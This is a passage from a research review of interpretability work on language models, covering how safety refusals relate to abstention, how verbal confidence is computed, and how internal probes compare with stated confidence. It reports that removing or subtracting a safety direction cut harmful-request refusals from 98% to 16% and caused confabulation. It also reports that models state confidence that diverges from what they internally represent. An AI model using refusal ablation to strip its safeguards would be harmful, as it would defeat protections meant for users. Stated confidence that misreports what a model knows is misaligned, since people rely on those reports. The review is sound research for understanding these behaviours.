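Son and colleagues' figure is probably higher partly because they drew both kinds of prompt from areas such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse. A request for a fictional person's phone number may activate a model's safety training as well as any signal that the person is unknown. Their figure also comes from the layer where the two directions agree most. But they found strong alignment in two newer models and in another matched set of prompts based on a published safety test, so the result isn't limited to one set of prompts.

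They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction, which sounds like stronger evidence than it is. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the other two, so this figure follows from the cosine similarity:

share along the common direction = √((1 + cosine similarity) / 2)

Two directions at right angles to each other would still score 0.71.

The lowest figures also need careful interpretation. Du and Hu get an average similarity of 0.09 after removing the 100 main ways in which hidden states vary among answerable questions. Without that step, the average is 0.24 and the highest value is 0.78. Itai and colleagues' 0.19 is still well above the value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions.

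#### Removing the safety direction

Removing a direction and measuring how the model's behaviour changes is a more direct test than measuring angles. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%. Abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change that was not statistically significant, so abstention in that model doesn't depend on the safety direction. Removing the abstention direction had only a weak effect, which made the reverse test less informative.

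Itai and colleagues got a different result in Qwen3-4B. When asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character, and it gave no name. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model wrote in its reasoning that Trenton was a main character, and it named an actress who doesn't exist. The directions for missing knowledge and for safety each affected the other kind of abstention. A third direction, for ambiguous questions, affected abstention for missing knowledge but not safety refusals.

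The two experiments used different operations as well as different models. With x as the hidden state and r as the safety direction (scaled to length 1), they were:

Aaliyan's removal: x − (x · r) r

Itai and colleagues' subtraction: x − 16 r

Removing the safety direction sets the model's activation along it to zero. Subtracting it can push the activation far below zero, which could act as a signal to comply with almost anything. The same model could therefore fit both Itai and colleagues' finding that a strong enough subtraction can cause confabulation and Aaliyan's finding that ordinary abstention can survive removal.

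#### Separate triggers and a shared way of refusing

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for most pairs of types had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The more strongly a direction was added, the more requests the model refused, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

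Removing the safety direction separated the types of refusal better. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared by many types of refusal and others specific to one type.

Kazei found three directions for abstention in Qwen3-1.7B that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but steering the model along any of them produced the same kind of opening words. Quite different signals can evidently lead to the same output, so similar steering effects are weak evidence that two kinds of refusal begin in the same way.

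In Haiku, refusing a harmful request and abstaining when it doesn't know the answer seem to begin differently. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, apparently learned in pretraining, activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. When the model abstains on the question about Batkin, the process instead involves the chat format, an unfamiliar name and the absence of "known answer" signals. The two kinds of refusal probably have mostly separate triggers but share some of the later machinery that produces the reply.

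Son and colleagues propose the reverse order, in which the model selects refusal first and the reason for it later. Their evidence is that the two directions align most closely between a quarter and halfway through the layers and become clearly different near the end. The shared direction in the last layer promotes words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal".

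But their probes partly distinguished the two kinds of refusal even in early layers. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised abstentions with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on abstentions recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy (chance is 50%). This gap was present from the early layers onwards, so the late differences may reflect when the model chooses its wording rather than when it first represents the reason for refusing.

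A model can represent that a question is impossible without reliably refusing to answer it. Du and Hu found a single direction that separated impossible maths and code questions from valid ones with an average AUROC of 0.939, but the models still often answered the impossible ones. One model gave 0 as the value of an undefined cotangent. In the models that responded best to steering, steering along this direction changed whether they acknowledged the problem 33 to 52 percentage points more often than steering along a random direction did. The direction was already nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction in the base models, and later training apparently did not connect the two.

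Training can make abstention and safety refusal interfere with each other even if their triggers are separate. Son and colleagues fine-tuned models to do both, in each order. Teaching abstention first preserved the models' general abilities and factual accuracy. Teaching safety refusal first produced high rates of safety refusal but made the models substantially worse at general tasks and at questions they had been able to answer.

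## How a model produces its stated confidence

When someone asks a language model how confident it is in an answer, the model could compute a rating then from the question and answer, or it could retrieve an assessment it made before the request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these possibilities just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. They tested them mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They also asked whether the rating reflects more than the answer's token probabilities.

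### Two positions in the prompt

The prompt shows Gemma a trivia question and the answer it gave earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the next token Gemma produces is the start of its rating. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

The hidden state at the line break can't reflect the instructions, which come later. If it still influences the rating, Gemma must have assessed the answer before processing the instructions. Cached retrieval predicts that changing this hidden state will change the rating, and that the effect will appear in earlier layers than at the final colon. Just-in-time computation predicts that the rating will stay the same.

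### Changing the hidden states

The researchers changed the hidden state at one token and one layer at a time.

| Experiment | Change | Effect at the line break | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a high- or low-confidence direction | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 21–25 | Same, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Hide the answer, then restore one original hidden state | Part of the confidence returns, most at layer 25 | Nearly all returns, but only after layer 30 |
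| Noising | Replace the hidden state with an average | Some ratings change, most at layer 25 | Same, after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Copy the hidden state from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same, in later layers |

All four results are consistent with cached retrieval. The token just after the line break served as a control, and changing it had no effect in any of the experiments.

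To get a steering direction, the researchers took the average hidden state for Gemma's 25 most confident answers and subtracted the average for its 25 least confident ones. All 50 answers were right, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering failed at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token. This suggests that the rating doesn't come directly from the process that chose the answer.

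In the patching experiment, hiding the answer made Gemma choose the lowest rating. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the final colon's hidden state recovered far more, but this is weak evidence of where the rating came from, because the model converts that hidden state directly into its output.

The swaps tested whether the line break stores confidence or just the content of the answer. Copying a hidden state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the second answer's rating, and copying from a high-confidence answer to a low-confidence one raised it. Copying between answers with similar ratings had no comparable effect. However, a property correlated with confidence could produce the same result. If Gemma's low-confidence answers mostly concern obscure people, for example, the copied state might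 reflect how familiar the person is to the model instead of a judgment about the answer.

### How the signal reaches the rating

Kumaran and colleagues then traced how information reaches the rating by blocking attention between particular tokens, as Geva and colleagues had done for factual recall. When they blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked its attention to the control token. So the model does not compute the rating at the colon by attending directly to the answer.

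Blocking the colon's attention to the line break also had no effect with the original prompt. Its instructions contain more than a hundred tokens, any of which could pass the signal along. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, most at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, most at layers 22–28. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

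Further tests with the long prompt suggest that this is not the only route.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| Same, but the line break can still read that token | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| Same, but the line break can still read the answer | 40% |

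When only the line break could attend to the answer, many of the ratings stayed the same, but 40% still changed. Some of the missing information probably passes through the instructions, where the model has already begun to process the request. The model could therefore make part of the assessment after the request, though not at the final colon. The researchers describe cached retrieval as the main mechanism, not the only one.

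The experiments show that when Gemma reads an answer, it assesses the answer before it sees a request for a rating. It seems likely that Gemma does the same when writing an answer, but the researchers don't test this directly. They argue that showing Gemma its answer produces the same hidden state at the line break as writing it would, which is true only if all the earlier text is the same. In these experiments, the earlier text was different. The prompt that showed Gemma its answer began with a statement that it would see an answer it had given before, while the prompt that originally produced the answer began with the confidence instructions.

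The main results held for a 0–100 scale, for maths and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but adding noise there had no effect. Its reasoning text also contained information about confidence, which could have replaced what the noise removed.

### Did the interventions stay within the natural range?

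Very strong steering had exaggerated the role of Gemma 2's name features, so Kumaran and colleagues checked how far their own interventions moved the hidden states. They concluded that every intervention kept the states within the ordinary variation between questions. Their figures support this for the weaker of their two main steering strengths but not for the stronger one. At layer 25, only about 5% of pairs of ordinary questions had line-break states with a cosine similarity below 0.998. The weaker steering left the state with a similarity of 0.999 to the original, but the stronger steering reduced it to between 0.992 and 0.994.

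Even the weaker steering may have been unnatural in one respect. It added a vector about 6% as long as the hidden state, which is roughly the distance between two states with a similarity of 0.998:

√(2 × (1 − 0.998)) ≈ 0.06

Steering puts the whole difference between hidden states into one direction, whereas ordinary questions differ in many, so the check would not reveal an extreme value in that direction. This limitation matters less for patching and swapping, which use hidden states from real runs. Those experiments also supported cached retrieval.

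### More than token probabilities

If stated confidence were just a reading of token probabilities, the probabilities should predict it well. The researchers summarised the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. They then calculated how much the hidden state at the line break added:

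added share = share explained by both − share explained by token probabilities

The added share reached 38 percentage points at layer 40. The ratings are partly unstable, which limits how much of their variation any signal can explain. When Gemma rated the same answers under two different prompts, the correlation was 0.63, so one set of ratings explained about 40% of the variation in the other, and 10% is low even compared with that.

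Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The result shows that stated confidence contains information besides token probabilities, but that information may not concern correctness. In the same data, average token probability predicted which answers were right slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

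### Errors that stated confidence misses

If the line break stores an assessment of the answer, that assessment should also help the model notice its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested this by showing Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asking whether each was correct, and then asking for a second answer.

Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. After the second attempt, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

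The researchers then tried to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Token probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe at the line break reached 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. The probe therefore identified errors that Gemma had rated with fairly high confidence but would later reject.

This comparison favours the probe because it reads a hidden state from the same run in which Gemma gives its verdict, whereas the stated confidence came from an earlier run. The probe also predicts Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct. Gemma confirmed two thirds of the errors, and the probe can only predict that Gemma will confirm these answers, not identify them as wrong.

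Predicting which errors Gemma could correct was harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence barely predicted which of these were right, with an AUROC of 0.52, and the probe reached only 0.61. The probe reached 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not written. But Gemma may already have known the right answers to those questions, so the probe could have been detecting ordinary knowledge of the facts.

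Patching again showed that the line break can influence error detection, which the researchers measured with d′. This measure is zero when a model confirms wrong answers as readily as right ones. Hiding the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. But replacing the line break's hidden state with an average made detection worse only when the researchers did the same to the last token of the answer, so the two tokens seem to carry overlapping information.

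### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model could hold useful information about an answer and still give an inaccurate confidence rating. In Cacioli's tests on Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence performed close to chance, while probes on the hidden states had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84. Cacioli calls this a readout failure. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no overall correlation (0.086) between stated confidence and their internal and behavioural measures. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models and 10 tasks, also reports weak agreement between stated and internal confidence on individual questions.

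Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, they asked for confidence before the model answered, so the model had no finished answer to assess. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

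Nearly perpendicular directions can still give similar scores, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes, so Miao and Ungar also compared groups of directions for accuracy and for stated confidence. The strongest correlation they found between the two groups was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing ten directions for accuracy hardly affected the prediction of stated confidence. In this model, the representations of accuracy and stated confidence therefore seem to be separate, though not completely.

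This finding shows where the problem is more than why it occurs. If a model's confidence ratings are only weakly related to its accuracy, probes for the two will generally differ, whatever the reason. The accuracy probe may also have learned which types of question are hard, like other probes trained on right and wrong answers.

The researchers also compared asking the model only for its confidence with asking it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. Here they found the confidence and accuracy directions from differences between average hidden states instead of trained probes. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when they asked only for confidence and fell as low as −0.63 with the combined request. They call this effect "reasoning contamination", but they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request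 to solve the problem may be enough to cause the change.

The researchers found a confidence direction by asking the same questions with 11 different instructions, from extremely cautious to neutral, and comparing high ratings with low ones for each question. Steering along this direction reliably changed the ratings. On maths problems, it moved Mistral 7B's average confidence from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%.

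They then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question. This reduced the expected calibration error on maths problems from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The steered ratings were averages over 50 samples. This demonstrates that the rating can follow an internal signal, but the probe supplies its estimate before the steering, so a developer could show that estimate to the user without steering the model.

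### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it sound sure when it is wrong. They asked two chat models with 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the rating, they measured:

confidence preference = average score of six high ratings (70 to 99) − average score of six low ratings (0 to 30)

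They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and measured this preference again. They kept the cases where the preference fell sharply and traced which components were responsible.

Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and many were the same across three sets of questions. The researchers treated the model as a network of connections between components. On two of the question sets, removing 3,000 of these connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the model's preference for high ratings.

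Those components don't appear to check whether an answer is right. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", though he was a politician. The researchers tried several kinds of replacement answer.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in confidence preference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
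| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence reflects what it said rather than what is true.

The choice of cases makes this result less surprising. The researchers kept questions where the right answer reduced the model's confidence, so the model probably didn't recognise that answer as right. They excluded those where the right answer raised confidence, and these involved a different set of components. Models this size may therefore respond to correctness in some cases and simply favour their own answer in others.

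Steering the ten most important components greatly reduced calibration error but did not always improve the confidence ratings overall. For Llama on one set of questions, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Knowing that a problem has no solution

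A similar gap appears in mathematics. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions that have no solution because they lack information or contain a contradiction. In one problem, the two letters on a licence plate must be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered that 1,170 plates are possible.

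The researchers trained two probes on the hidden states of seven models as they wrote their replies. A knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and a verbalisation probe predicted whether the reply would treat it as solvable. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe indicated that there was no solution, while the verbalisation probe correctly predicted that Llama would give one. Across the models, the knowledge probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87, and the verbalisation probe's from 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes' directions had cosine similarities of 0.26 to 0.65, so they overlapped much more than the directions in Miao and Ungar's study.

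Telling the models that a problem was probably unsolvable made them abstain more often. In Gemma 4 31B, this hint reversed the prediction of the verbalisation probe alone in 55% of cases, the knowledge probe alone in 8%, and both probes in 7%. Xiros and colleagues take this to mean that hints mainly change what a model says about solvability, not what it knows.

But the way the probes were trained would tend to produce this pattern. Each probe was trained on replies to all the prompts together. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the prompt, so training would tend to make the knowledge probe ignore hints. The verbalisation probe's label, however, changed whenever a hint changed the reply. That probe could also use signs of the verdict in text the model had already written.

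Steering increased abstention on unsolvable problems in two Qwen models. At high steering strengths, the smaller one also abstained on most of the solvable problems, unless the researchers steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' readings but not the replies. These two models may therefore contain the knowledge direction without using it to decide whether to abstain.

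### Self-evaluation or readiness to commit

A model that gives poor confidence ratings may still assess its answers well but report the result badly. But the stored signal may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models learned only later that they could either give the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

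The test compares how well a confidence score predicts this decision with how well it predicts correctness:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

In four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ratings in words predicted the decision better every time, with a median gap of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities were also better at predicting which answers were right.

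A gap alone doesn't prove that the rating measures commitment. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, the rating will predict its decisions perfectly, even if the rating is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

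The remainder may not be a distinct signal of commitment, because it could include random errors in the model's estimate that also affect its later decision. Either way, it is little help to a user in judging whether the answer is right. This weakens the earlier argument that because stated confidence contains more than token probabilities, it must reflect a richer assessment of the answer.

In both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain, even though the model had not yet seen that option. The state reflected this decision more strongly than it reflected whether the answer was correct, and the directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly perpendicular. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

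The error-detection results also fit this account, because the line break predicted Gemma's verdict on its answers much better than it predicted which corrections would succeed. Still, most of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong, and all four models in the commitment study abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Models seem to evaluate their answers, but their stated confidence is probably closer to a willingness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

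## Internal signals compared with stated confidence

In most studies that score both signals on the same answers, a probe trained on right and wrong answers detects errors better than stated confidence does. This may be because stated confidence partly reflects how likely a model is to stick with its answer. But much of the probe's advantage is in calibration, which developers can often improve without a probe, and token probabilities sometimes rank answers nearly as well as the probe.

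### The main results

The comparisons cover very different tasks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of news events. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 detection methods and 17 datasets, from trivia to computer code. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) used questions about company accounts to compare a probe with signals from the model's output scores.

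*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses arithmetic problems with an error inserted into an earlier step. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tests small models that accept images on identifying the food in photographs of varying quality.

The table gives the AUROC of each signal. The middle column shows the best signal from the model's output scores, either token probabilities or P(True). P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. For OpenHalDet, the figures are averages over up to eight sets of questions, and the probe is Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

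| Model and task | Stated confidence | Best output signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.76 | – | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.67 | – | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.69 | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OpenHalDet questions | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHalDet questions | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenHalDet questions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
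| Qwen3-14B, OpenHalDet questions | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, company accounts | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, company accounts, only answers it always repeats | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detecting an inserted arithmetic error | – | 0.62 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, photographs with strong glare | 0.69 | 0.91 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, very dark photographs | 0.68 | 0.62 | – |

### Calibration and ranking

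The probe for Eternis-Forecaster ranked answers no better than stated confidence did, but its calibration error was about half as large (0.044 compared with 0.093). The model was overconfident when it stated high confidence. Its forecasts were right 70% of the time at about 93% confidence and 44% of the time at about 75% confidence.

The probe, however, was trained on labelled forecasts, whereas the stated confidence came straight from the model. A developer with the same labels could remove much of the calibration gap, at least on similar questions, by adjusting the stated confidence from 93% to 70% and from 75% to 44%. On questions from two news sources outside the training data, the probe was still better calibrated, but by a smaller margin (0.064 compared with 0.089 for one source and 0.140 compared with 0.178 for the other).

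Stated confidence was much worse in the two GLM models, which Sarfati and colleagues used without further training. The probe reduced calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 in GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 in GLM-4.5-Air. It also ranked answers better than stated confidence did. Some of the reasoning already contained an answer or a probability, which could have helped the probe. Without those cases, its AUROC lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111). The GLM-4.7-Flash lead may be due to chance.

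*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains of a similar size. On factual recall and logical reasoning, probes on open models nearly halved the calibration error of stated confidence and raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15.

Sarfati and colleagues also ran a stricter test on competition maths problems. They trained a probe on about 4,000 other maths problems and compared it with token probabilities and rescaled stated confidence. On 580 answers from Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probability, the next best signal. They then trained Qwen3-8B to state better calibrated confidence. For the trained version, rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the next best signal.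 Training and rescaling can therefore remove a probe's advantage in calibration without removing its advantage in ranking.

### Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a better signal

On the OpenHalDet questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.19 higher than that of stated confidence, depending on the model, but only 0 to 0.05 higher than that of the best output signal. So on these questions, using the model's output scores gave most of the same improvement over stated confidence.

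Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was also one of the better methods. Li and colleagues tested eight methods that read a model's internal states, and the methods' average AUROC on these questions was only 0.66 to 0.70. One of them, CCS, uses unlabelled data to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and it scored 0.56 on Llama 3.1 8B. Labelled training data probably explains some of the difference between methods, but it can't explain all of it, because MIND, which learns from hidden states without labelled answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

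The advantage also depended on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose and call software tools, stated confidence scored 0.54, token probability 0.83 and the classifier 0.93. For summaries of news articles, the same signals scored 0.56, 0.64 and 0.67. The benchmark leaves out abstentions, which could make stated confidence look worse than it would in practice, since abstentions will usually come with low stated confidence.

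Ferdous also studies token probabilities, but calls them internal confidence. Qwen2-VL-2B classified 100 food photographs in 19 conditions, choosing from four labels each time. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. On clean photographs, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and stated confidence 0.49, but the model got only one of those photographs wrong, so both figures depend on a single error.

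Conditions with more errors give better evidence. Under strong glare, which produced 13 wrong answers, token probability clearly outperformed stated confidence (0.91 compared with 0.69). But it did no better than stated confidence on very dark photographs, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while average token probability fell by only about 6 percentage points. A system that relied on token probability to decide when to ask a person for help would have accepted many wrong answers. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trials with the best prompt.

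### Errors that the model repeats

Token probabilities and agreement between samples can both fail to reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Wang looked for such errors by asking three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters questions about company filings. The models had to find the relevant figures in a document and calculate a result. Wang then sampled eight more answers to each question. When all eight agreed with the original, the answer was still wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model.

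P(True) is the nearest thing to a self-report in the study, which doesn't include confidence stated in words. Wang also trained a classifier on P(True) and the token probabilities together, using the same labelled answers as the probe. The table gives the AUROC for answers that the model always repeated.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
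| Output signals combined, with training | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

Output signals were bound to do poorly here, because selecting only answers that the model always repeats removes much of the variation in its confidence. Across all answers, the probe outperformed the trained combination by only 0.02 to 0.08. Part of the probe's score also comes from features of the text rather than the model's knowledge, since a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached 0.625.

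The probe would still be useful to a company that can't check every answer. If reviewers checked a fifth of Qwen's answers, choosing them by probe score would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when choosing by P(True) and 20% when choosing at random.

The document contained the figures needed, so most of these errors were not confabulations. The probe's advantage was greatest when the model had found the right figures but miscalculated, or when it got the sign wrong. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that probes detect association-driven errors better than token probability does, though not well.

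Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and grouped the ones that estimate uncertainty by the type of signal they use. Methods based on internal signals flagged the largest share of confabulations. Methods based on verbal uncertainty flagged the smallest share of confabulations, but the largest share of replies that admitted uncertainty. That makes sense, because those replies express uncertainty in their wording, while confabulations are worded confidently.

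The evidence for this contrast is thin. The verbal group has only two methods. One also belongs to the internal group, and the other looks for verbal uncertainty as a linear feature, so neither consists of simply asking the model for a confidence figure. The study also scores each method by the share of errors it flags, so a method that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues asked models to answer two sets of factual questions and give a confidence score with each answer. Wrong answers usually came with high scores, while scores were close to zero when the model said it didn't know. The scores therefore added little to what the wording of the replies already showed.

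Their results also suggest that confabulations get harder to detect as models learn to abstain. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of confabulations when the labels came only from instructions to answer. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know" and counted only the confabulations that the models still asserted, the average rose to 50%.

### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

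Goel and colleagues tested whether a signal that something is wrong also predicts a wrong final answer. They replaced one step in a chain of arithmetic with a mistake, such as a result ten times too large, and carried the wrong value through the later steps. A probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models and settings. When asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always gave the lowest or highest possible score, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

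The same probe could not predict which errors would change the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. This result follows largely from the study's design, though Goel and colleagues describe it as a gap between what models know and what they say. They had trained the probe to detect corruption, and every chain in the second test was corrupt. A perfect corruption detector would give them all the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

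The definition of failure is also narrow. A chain counted as a failure only if the model solved the clean version and got the corrupted one wrong. Most of the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so most of their wrong answers didn't count as failures. A probe trained to predict all wrong answers might have done better.

The near-perfect detection is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the corruption was detectable from the prompt's wording and numbers. In one model, the average of the prompt's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, was enough to detect corruption with an AUROC of about 0.91.

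In a more informative intervention, the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step. The probe then fired in only 32–39% of cases instead of nearly all, but accuracy did not improve accordingly, so whatever the probe detected was probably not the main reason for the wrong answers.

### How much is already in the output

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is present in the model's output scores. In their main example, they gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names.

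The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. This looks like strong evidence that the model had information about which conclusions were valid but didn't use it in its answers.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logit margin, here the score of YES minus the score of NO, which needs no probe. The margin was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always answered YES. But it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose the margin is 5 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The model would answer YES to both, but answering YES only when the margin is above 3 would get both right.

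The researchers chose such a threshold, about 2.9, using 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Because half of the conclusions were valid, setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labels. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect, moving the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero and raising accuracy to 82%.

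The gap between the margin and the probe was much smaller in larger models.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Logit margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's lower accuracy has another cause. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO.

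#### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers don't indicate what is true, comparing the margin with a probe's output can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | Logit margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold, or adding examples to the prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Reading the hidden states |
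| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that the probe can read |

The logic task mostly shows miscalibration, with a small amount of concealment. To look for the other cases, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The position alone gave no clue to the right answer. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This result is closer to concealment, although the concealed signal was fairly weak.

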